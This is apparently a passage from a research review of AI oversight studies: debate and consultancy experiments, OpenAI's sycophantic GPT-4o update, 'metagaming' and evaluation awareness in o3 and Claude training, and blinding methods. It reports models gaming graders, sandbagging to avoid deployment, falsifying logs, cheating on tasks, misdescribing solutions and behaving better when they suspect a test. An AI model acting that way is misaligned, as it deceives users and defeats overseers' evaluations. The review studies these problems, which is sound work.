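Judges switched answers in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, which seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues' statement that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. Judges switched more readily when the consultant was right, so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. But most judges were right at first, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong, and their ability was not enough to make up for this. When the consultant agreed with a judge's mistake, the judge corrected it less than a fifth of the time.

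Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

In addition to using AI juries, the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people in five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or lab-grown embryo models. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

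Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate experiment and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancy, though the fall was well within chance. The comparison is imperfect because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. It also started below 50% on two-choice questions, so even switching answers at random would have raised its accuracy.

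The pattern of switching is more convincing. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had been wrong (41%) or right (44%), yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate greatly improved the accuracy of participants who started with false beliefs, but most were still wrong afterwards. Carro and colleagues first asked participants about the general topic, for instance whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. Those who got this wrong were right about the specific statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it.

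The highest accuracy came from voting. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 hypothetical groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%, a difference of two groups, so the evidence for weighting is weak. In the experiment where people actually discussed the debate with one another, discussion made them more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

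Results were mixed when AI models judged the same debates. Among models with no implanted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and accuracy for the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and might confuse them.

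In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with personas that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI judges with a belief in their prompt were mostly about as accurate as people. The instruction to hold a belief may have overridden what those models knew, so they are an uncertain guide to how people with real beliefs would behave.

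### Why the results differ

Debate looks better relative to consultancy when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Outside an experiment, an AI usually gives the answer it considers best, and raters can find it hard to be more accurate than if they just copied that answer. The table compares raters' accuracy with the accuracy of the AI's own answers, or of the answers that researchers assigned to it.

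| Study | Who chose the AI's answer | Rater without help | Copying the AI | Rater with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | The AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Same study, online research | The AI | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | The AI | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Same study, divided tasks | The AI | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | The AI | 67.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
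| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Researchers | 61.4% | 49% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | Researchers | 51.3% | 50% | 48.8% |

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its side. With AI judges, debate then had no consistent overall advantage over consultancy, but it did help when the AI had chosen the wrong side. Recchia and colleagues found much the same with people who read arguments for both answers. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published trial with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had outperformed consultancy where the AI chooses its side. The two studies of judges with prior beliefs did not test this version of consultancy, because both assigned the sides. Letting the AI choose also brings back the risk that it will pick the side its judge already favours.

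Raters' own knowledge also matters. The clearest case of AI-assisted raters doing better than both unaided raters and the AI alone comes from Jain and colleagues, who tested 280 sentences they selected because the AI was unsure of them. Unaided raters were already better than the AI on those sentences. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants began barely above chance and could not match the model. That starting point is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

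But raters who know less than the AI can still catch many of its errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing court cases in which one party had failed to respond. On their own, the reviewers were less accurate than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by relying on it too much. Separate legal requirements may be easier to check than a single overall answer, though the study did not compare the two.

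## Records from training runs and released models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, on 29 April and 2 May. The evidence is limited to what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, because the episode was not a planned study of agreement.

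### An update that users liked

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

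Mixing in a second reward can reverse what training favours. Suppose the main reward scores corrections of a false belief 0.3 points above endorsements, while a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores endorsements 0.5 points above corrections. If the second reward makes up 30% of the total, corrections still lead by 0.06 points, but at 45%, endorsements lead by 0.06. A developer who tested only the lower weight would not see the reversal.

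Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the company's launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

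OpenAI had therefore used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. An A/B test cannot detect a bias that it shares with the reward. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI overruled them because they could offer only an impression, while the numbers were favourable.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early and comment on them. These changes address the testing more directly than the reward. The accounts don't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI made several changes to the model at once and published no comparison with versions that left out one change.

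### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

GPT-4o answered without first writing out its reasoning, so the record covers only what it did, but OpenAI's o3 does write out its reasoning. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described how that reasoning changed during training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They borrow "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task does not mention. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or has not decided whether it is in training, a test or real use.

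In one example, the instructions tell the model not to use code for its calculations. It considers using code anyway, but obeys after reasoning that someone could see the code run. In another, the model faces an impossible programming task and considers whether hidden tests will expose a workaround.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that taught o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves honestly and safely when tempted not to, the share of outputs in which o3 said it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment evaluations from which o3 could have learned this directly. On capabilities evaluations, the share stayed at zero, but the wider category of metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation.

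In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. The model also increasingly used strange words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers had to read many outputs by hand to notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen something similar in GPT-5, which seemed to use the name of Redwood Research for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing.

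The reasoning also depended on what was at stake. In one version of a task, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, and in another that scoring below it would. Awareness of being tested grew over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform, so the model was not simply talking more about tests in general.

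None of this produced a significant net change in o3's rate of misaligned actions, which fluctuated over the training period. The researchers also found very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks and no sign that the model had adopted a villainous persona.

### When the reasoning disappears from view

Metagaming rose on some tests and fell on others between the late checkpoint and the released o3, which had been through safety training. The table gives the shares of outputs showing metagaming that Schoen and Nitishinskaya report.

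| Test | Metagaming, late training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes. Let m be the share of outputs in which the model takes a grader into account, and v the chance that it writes this down when it does. The measured rate is then m × v. In the log task, this rate fell by a factor of about 20, which could mean that the model thinks about graders less often, that it is less likely to mention them when it does, or both.

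The near-disappearance of falsified logs doesn't show whether the model came to value honesty or learned that graders reward it, since it would stop falsifying logs in either case. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on ways to distinguish the two. They also warn that training a model not to write reasoning about graders, or not to trigger a detector of it, may only teach the model to avoid detection.

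Metagaming was rare in real use. Monitors flagged it, and people confirmed it, in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates use different units and come from different models, so they cannot be compared. They also don't show that the behaviour mostly goes away outside tests, because few ordinary requests give a model a reason to think about oversight, whereas the alignment tests are full of supervisors, rules and penalties. The rates leave out any metagaming that the monitors missed or the model did not write down.

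### Signs inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, covers both written speculation about graders and signs of unwritten speculation in the model's internal activity.

The written cases mostly come from early in reinforcement learning, on tasks where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Nobody had told the model it was being graded, but the bare machine with one usable application and the unusually detailed instructions were clues. While adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, it wondered whether "the grader" would look for a signature, reread the instructions and listed what the grader would probably check. In another case, the user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. It guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier instead of asking the user about the date.

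Anthropic found that in around 0.1% of training episodes, the model worked out what would please a grader even where this was not what the task asked for. Anthropic saw no clear cases of similarly overt reasoning in the final model. However, on a test of dangerous capabilities, when two parts of the task conflicted, a version of Opus 4.8 without safety training favoured the part it thought the grader could verify.

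To look for awareness that the model had not written down, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short description. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across reinforcement learning and decoded the activity at 50 random points in each. A Claude model then judged whether each description was about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, the model was aware of a grader without the prompt suggesting one and without writing this down. A second classifier labelled 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, as ones where the model was trying to game the grader.

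The 5% covers any awareness of a grader, while the 0.1% covers only speculation that departed from the task's intent, so comparing them does not show that the model hid about 98% of its thoughts about graders. The 0.5% is a closer match for the 0.1%, but that comparison is also rough because the two measures treat prompts that mention grading differently.

Anthropic warns that the 5% figure could be too low, since it examined only a small fraction of each episode. The figure could also be too high. If one positive description is enough to flag an episode, a classifier that wrongly flags one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 4.9% of episodes with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), assuming independent errors. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness is not simply an artifact of the tool, but it does not trust the tool to give precise rates. The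 figure is also an average over training, so the rate in the released model may differ.

A separate search of the model's internal features found a case closer to sycophancy. When the model dropped a correct claim and agreed with a user who had objected to it, a feature that Anthropic labels "not legitimate" became active. This suggests that the model was echoing the user while still representing its new answer as wrong. Because the case came from an automated search for suspicious cases, it doesn't show how often models give way for this reason.

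### Later Claude models

Anthropic had encountered the issue before Opus 4.8, and its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on unwritten awareness of graders in training. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, Anthropic described reasoning about being graded as significant and not always written down. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading and 6% showed active exploitation. These figures are not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 5%, which came from training as a whole.

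Anthropic reported that sycophancy had improved markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, but that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The second finding makes the first less reassuring, because a model that recognises a sycophancy test may behave better in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than anything about graders.

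Anthropic announced the latest release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An AI investigator examined the internal activity behind each transcript in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of this model, and an AI judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice.

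| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the forum writer cheema (2026), who objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's choices. The objection is a good one. If the awareness made Mythos 5.2 more honest in 43% of its audits, the audit would overstate its honesty elsewhere. If it mostly made the model play along with scenarios it thought were fictional, the audit might understate the model's honesty.

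### Task interpretation or gaming

Much of this reasoning could be ordinary task interpretation. A person given a strange assignment will wonder who wants it and how they will check the result, and a model has little besides its prompt from which to infer this. Critics of the metagaming study add that its definition depends on a boundary only the researchers can see, because they invent a supervisor and write a story around the task. A model that thinks about the supervisor is reasoning within the story, while one that thinks about whoever wrote the story is metagaming, even though the second thought is more accurate. In one published transcript, the model is asked whether the question is part of a process by which developers oversee it, which is hard to answer without thinking about oversight.

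Some of Anthropic's examples fit this reading well. In the scheduling task, most of the model's reasoning would look like conscientious work if it had written "the client" instead of "the grader". The case where the date had passed is harder to excuse, because a conscientious worker would have asked the user.

Some critics also argue that the bad habits of released models are only habits, because they persist after a user has made clear that they are unwelcome, whereas a model pursuing approval would adapt. This is reasonable evidence that a model isn't trying to please whoever is reading, but weaker evidence that it isn't still writing for the graders it had in training, since a user's complaints don't change what those graders preferred.

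Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept part of the critics' case, writing that metagaming does no harm in itself and may be useful for many tasks. They worry that a model that behaves well because it expects a monitor may stop when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching. Anthropic took a similar position on Opus 4.8. It found the early examples concerning because they implied that the model, at that stage, prioritised appearing to succeed over succeeding. But the released model misled users about its work less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic did not expect significant new problems.

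The two sides therefore disagree less than the argument over definitions suggests. Reading a model's reasoning cannot show whether it would have acted differently if it had believed the grader wanted something else, so Højmark and colleagues changed that belief. Their result for o3 may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

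Another complaint is that companies choose which excerpts to publish. Anthropic presents its examples as the most interesting cases, and all the short examples in the metagaming study come from o3's late checkpoint in tests designed to tempt it. Both companies also published overall rates, which partly answers the complaint, but those rates depend on how AI classifiers label each case. In one borderline case, a classifier labeled a remark that a game had historically involved ethical decisions as awareness of being in an alignment test.

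Most of the classifiers at Anthropic are Claude models, which raises a further problem. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts for review, and Claude models also judged the decoded activity and scored the behavioural audits. If related models share errors, as studies of AI judges have found, a Claude reviewer may miss the errors it shares with the model under review.

Anthropic tested for favouritism by asking Claude models to score transcripts of an AI agent's work, varying whether it attributed them to Claude or to another company's model. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference for Claude. The largest preference in any condition was 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, from Opus 4.7. These results are good evidence against favouritism based on the name, but they do not rule out shared assumptions, because the same small Claude model had written all the transcripts and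 the test measured only the effect of the label. Outside testers provide a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.8 before its release and found that the model could tell evaluations from real use 79% of the time when asked, which limits what any tester can learn from its behaviour.

### What a comparison adds

A record of one training run can show that reasoning about graders became more common, but not why. The reward may have made the model care more about graders. It may also have made the model better at recognising tests, or more inclined to write down what it already recognised. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to train another copy on the same tasks with a different reward, and the records of o3 and Opus 4.8 include no such run. Without a controlled comparison, it is also impossible to conclude that safety training caused the falls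 in the log-falsification test, since the released o3 may have differed from the late checkpoint in other ways.

Anthropic came closer to a controlled test with Opus 4.8. It suppressed three patterns in the model's internal activity linked to awareness of being tested or monitored, then reran 200 audit scenarios. The model mentioned being tested less often and behaved moderately worse: it deceived more, cooperated more with misuse and left out important information more often. Anthropic also suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These changed behaviour in the same direction, though less, and one of them reduced mentions of testing about as much as the test-related patterns did. The suppression also made the model's writing worse. Awareness of tests therefore probably makes the model look somewhat better behaved in audits,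 but some of the measured effect comes from suppressing any pattern, whether or not it relates to testing.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, which the post describes as very tentative, using a task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The sentence may have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, and the test covered only one task.

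Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole benchmark, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that peralice at first took for grader mistakes, and it still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

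## Tests of hiding opinions from models and from evaluators

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a judgement or an answer. Perspective-hiding withholds the evaluator's opinion from the model, so the model cannot echo it. Hiding the AI's verdict from a rater keeps the rater's judgement independent. Researchers have tested both methods, although most of the tests on people come from fields other than AI evaluation.

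### Deleting the opinion

The most direct way to hide an opinion is to cut it out of the prompt. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a model do this itself. The model first rewrites the prompt, keeping the question and any useful context but leaving out the user's opinion, and then answers using only the rewritten version. They tested this with Meta's Llama 2 70B on 200 trivia prompts in which a user hesitantly suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one.

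| What the model answered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The original prompt and an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| The original and the rewritten prompt together | 74.5% |
| The rewritten prompt alone | 80.3% |
| A prompt that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Deleting the opinion recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. About a third of that gain disappeared when the model could still see the original text, so it could not fully ignore an opinion it had already identified.

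Deleting users' opinions also deletes correct hints. Llama 2, when told to be unbiased, was right 92% of the time if the user suggested the right answer and 38% if the user suggested a wrong one, compared with 82% when the user gave no opinion. At those rates, a user's suggestions would raise the model's accuracy only if more than about 81% of them were right, which is close to the model's own accuracy. Deleting opinions therefore makes most sense when the model knows more than the person.

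Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same trade-off on a much larger scale. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions with a right suggestion, a wrong suggestion or none. Every model was most accurate with the right suggestion and least accurate with the wrong one.

They also varied the wording. The most damaging version was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy to 28% when X was wrong, 29 points below the rate without an opinion. The next most damaging wording lowered accuracy by 16 points. The first result may exaggerate the models' deference, because a model could reasonably read the question as a request to repeat what "we" think.

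In one version, the user gave an opinion and added "I will be evaluating your response". In another, the user gave the same opinion and said they trusted AI expertise. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between the two versions. For these models, hiding that the user is an evaluator would therefore achieve little if the opinion stayed in the prompt.

Rewriting can also remove things the model needs. In a second task, Weston and Sukhbaatar asked for comments on written arguments and scored the comments for objectivity on a five-point scale. Comments based on rewritten prompts scored 3.82, higher than the 3.0 for prompts that had never contained a user's opinion, probably because the rewriting had toned down the arguments. The scale measured only how neutral a comment sounded, so a harsh review would have scored badly even if the argument deserved it. If a model is supposed to judge an argument,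 a rewriter that softens the argument makes it judge a different one. Weaker models also sometimes cut off long texts, such as poems, while copying them.

In the antibiotics case, a good rewriter would delete the rater's remark that they are fairly sure antibiotics help. It would have to keep the baby's age. It would also have to keep a remark that the doctor suspects a bacterial infection, because that is evidence even though it looks like an opinion.

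### Turning statements into questions

A gentler approach rephrases the user's opinion as a question, which keeps the topic but removes the user's commitment. For example, "Antibiotics would clear this up faster" becomes "Would antibiotics clear this up faster?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into matching statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). Two AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

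Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to the other forms scored 24 percentage points of the scale higher, and the scores rose with the user's certainty. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements, beliefs and convictions. The table shows how much each one lowered the log-odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to a control prompt.

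| Change | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| A separate model turns the text into a question, and the answering model sees only the question | 1.68 |
| The answering model turns the text into a question itself, then answers | 0.97 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.62 |

A fall of 1.68 in log-odds means the odds of a higher score dropped by a factor of about 5. The separate rewriter probably did better because the answering model never saw the user's own words, which is also why deleting the original text helped Llama 2. In another experiment, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the log-odds by only 0.23, while the plain instruction lowered them by 0.69.

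The effects are large, but the scoring method may account for part of them. Excessive agreement was one of the five things the judges scored, and a neutral question contains no stated view for a reply to agree with. The questions had no clear answers, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting made the replies more accurate. The two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also two of the three models tested.

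### Presenting the work as someone else's

An evaluator who wants an honest opinion of their own work can present it as a stranger's. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Seven models read 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the independent version, the prompt asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions". In the user-facing version, the model received the same post as a message from the user. An AI judge, whose labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, decided whether each reply found the person at fault.

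| Model | Found fault, independent | Found fault, user-facing | Criticisms withheld from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 43.5% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 68.0% | 27.7% |

The last column shows the share of each model's independent criticisms that it left out when addressing the user. Llama had the highest rate of the seven models and Claude the lowest. Models very rarely shifted in the other direction. Llama criticised a user after clearing the narrator in one post, and Claude never did.

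Models withheld more criticism when they were told about the user's mood. The share of withheld criticisms rose by 12.9 points on average when the system prompt described the user as lonely, and by 7.8 points even when it described the user as joyful. On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, models told about a negative mood mostly shifted to taking no position rather than agreeing outright.

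Hiding the author's identity clearly changes the verdict, but the comparison overstates how much of the change is sycophancy. The independent prompt asked for an evaluation, whereas the user-facing prompt contained only the post, so some models may have withheld criticism because nobody had asked for it. A cleaner test would ask for comments on "my actions" in one version and "the narrator's actions" in the other. The harsher verdict may also be wrong. Claude found fault with 94% of the narrators and Qwen 2.5 7B with 58%, so at least one of them was poorly calibrated.

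Changing only the pronoun has a similar effect on factual questions. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models. On average, the models chose a wrong answer 63.7% of the time when the user wrote "I believe" before it, and less often when the prompt said "They believe". Like the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested, they still sometimes followed the third party.

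Third-person wording may work for reasons unrelated to agreeing with the user. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used it on models that stand in for survey respondents and lists three possible explanations. The model may respond less as if it were being evaluated, it may have no user to agree with, or it may be doing a different task, predicting someone else's answer instead of giving its own. The study could not separate these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to any attempt to learn a model's "real" opinion by asking about a stranger.

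### Recording the rater's judgement first

The simplest way to keep an AI's opinion from influencing a rater is to have the rater write down a judgement before seeing the AI's. The main experiments on this come from teacher education, veterinary medicine, criminal justice and face recognition, and none involved rating a chatbot's answers for training.

The clearest result is from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half of the AI recommendations were good, and half contained a plausible mistake. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, while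 another saw it from the start.

| Final answer | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first helped a great deal when the advice was bad and seemed to do almost no harm when it was good. If the table's figures are right, judging first helps overall when the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the small loss under good advice is uncertain. Yan's adjusted estimate implies a loss nearer 5 points, which would raise the threshold to about 22%, though that loss too could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether judging first helps overall when the AI is usually right.

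Judging before seeing the AI's advice may have greater drawbacks for experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They also found the AI less useful, although the extra step did not make them slower. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a known drawback of having experts judge first is that they make less use of the AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate.

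The two experiments seem to conflict on whether judging first makes people more discerning or just more stubborn. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) supports the second reading. It reanalysed an earlier experiment on predicting risk and found that people who predicted first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount, but were not necessarily better at telling when to rely on it. Yan's trainees may have looked more discerning because each misleading recommendation contained one central error that conflicted with details in the scenario, whereas a radiologist looking at an ambiguous X-ray has no such contradiction to find.

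For oversight, though, the rater's first judgement is useful as well as the final answer. The first judgement cannot reflect the AI's opinion if the rater has not seen it, so a developer can keep both, using the first as an independent check and the second as the best available guess. If raters are reluctant to revise their judgements after seeing the AI's opinion, the first judgement is still just as useful as a check.

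Unless people record their own judgment before seeing an AI's, nobody can tell whether they agree with it or defer to it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating before confirming or modifying it. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest extreme over-reliance but don't establish it, because the 18% excludes prisoners with lower ratings and the officials never record what they would have thought on their own. In simulated criminal cases modelled on this arrangement, Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong AI assessment lowered people's accuracy more when they saw it before judging.

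### Showing the AI's verdict later, or only sometimes

A developer might also show the verdict only when it would be useful. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first version, participants could ask for the advice. They asked for it on about 27% of the pairs and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. They asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow whatever advice they got.

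In the second version, 86 participants decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's but not significantly better than with advice shown from the start. The more revealing figures concern the pairs that the AI got wrong:

| Decision | Share of the AI's errors that participants avoided |
|---|---|
| First decision, before any advice | 74% |
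| Final decision, after a contradicting verdict | 62% |
| Decision with advice shown from the start | 72% |

Participants avoided most of the AI's errors in their first decisions, but some then abandoned right answers after seeing that the AI disagreed. The system flagged only disagreements, so it gave no warning when a participant had made the same mistake as the AI. Any system with this design will miss such errors. The system also gave participants no chance to benefit from whatever scrutiny people apply when they see an AI's verdict alongside a pair of faces.

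Asking raters to disregard an AI's verdict is a poor substitute for hiding it. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people took an AI's judgements into account even after being told to ignore them. The compromise that did best in the Google DeepMind trial was to show raters the AI's evidence but withhold its verdict.

### Disguising who wrote an answer

An AI judge needs a different kind of blinding because the opinion most likely to sway it may be its own. Removing the names from two answers is not enough if the judge can recognise its own writing, so Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise it.

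Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, sometimes including its own. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Judges that could recognize their own answer in these pairs were more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.63).

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and more likely to choose the correct answer. The swaps did not seem to make the answer worse, since human raters considered the two versions equally good. They also affected judges' behaviour much more when made in the judges' own answers than when made in other models' answers.

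Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, although it should have almost vanished if style were the only cause. With no difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can remove self-preference completely without separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

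*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that such beliefs explain much of what earlier tests counted as self-preference. After the study corrected for how judges treat answers by a reference model, the measured bias on a set of mathematics problems fell from 46.6% to 8.3% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. In two smaller Qwen models, more than a third of the bias remained. Masking authorship can help with the part that depends on recognition, but not with the rest, which comes from errors the judge and the model share.

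### Where blinding leaks

Every method so far hides an opinion in one place, but the opinion may also appear elsewhere, most obviously in the wording of a question. The title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, is a question that gives away the speaker's view. A question can also assume the view. "How long a course of antibiotics should a baby with a cold have?" assumes that the baby should have antibiotics, but it contains no statement that a rewriter would flag as an opinion.

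Memory can also leak information about the user. A rewriter that edits only the current message doesn't change a stored profile or an earlier conversation, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that a profile alone could make a model markedly more agreeable. Li, Menon and colleagues' lonely user is a similar case, because the information that softened the model's verdict came from the system prompt while the post stayed the same. A developer who wants a blind evaluation should therefore start a new session with memory switched off.

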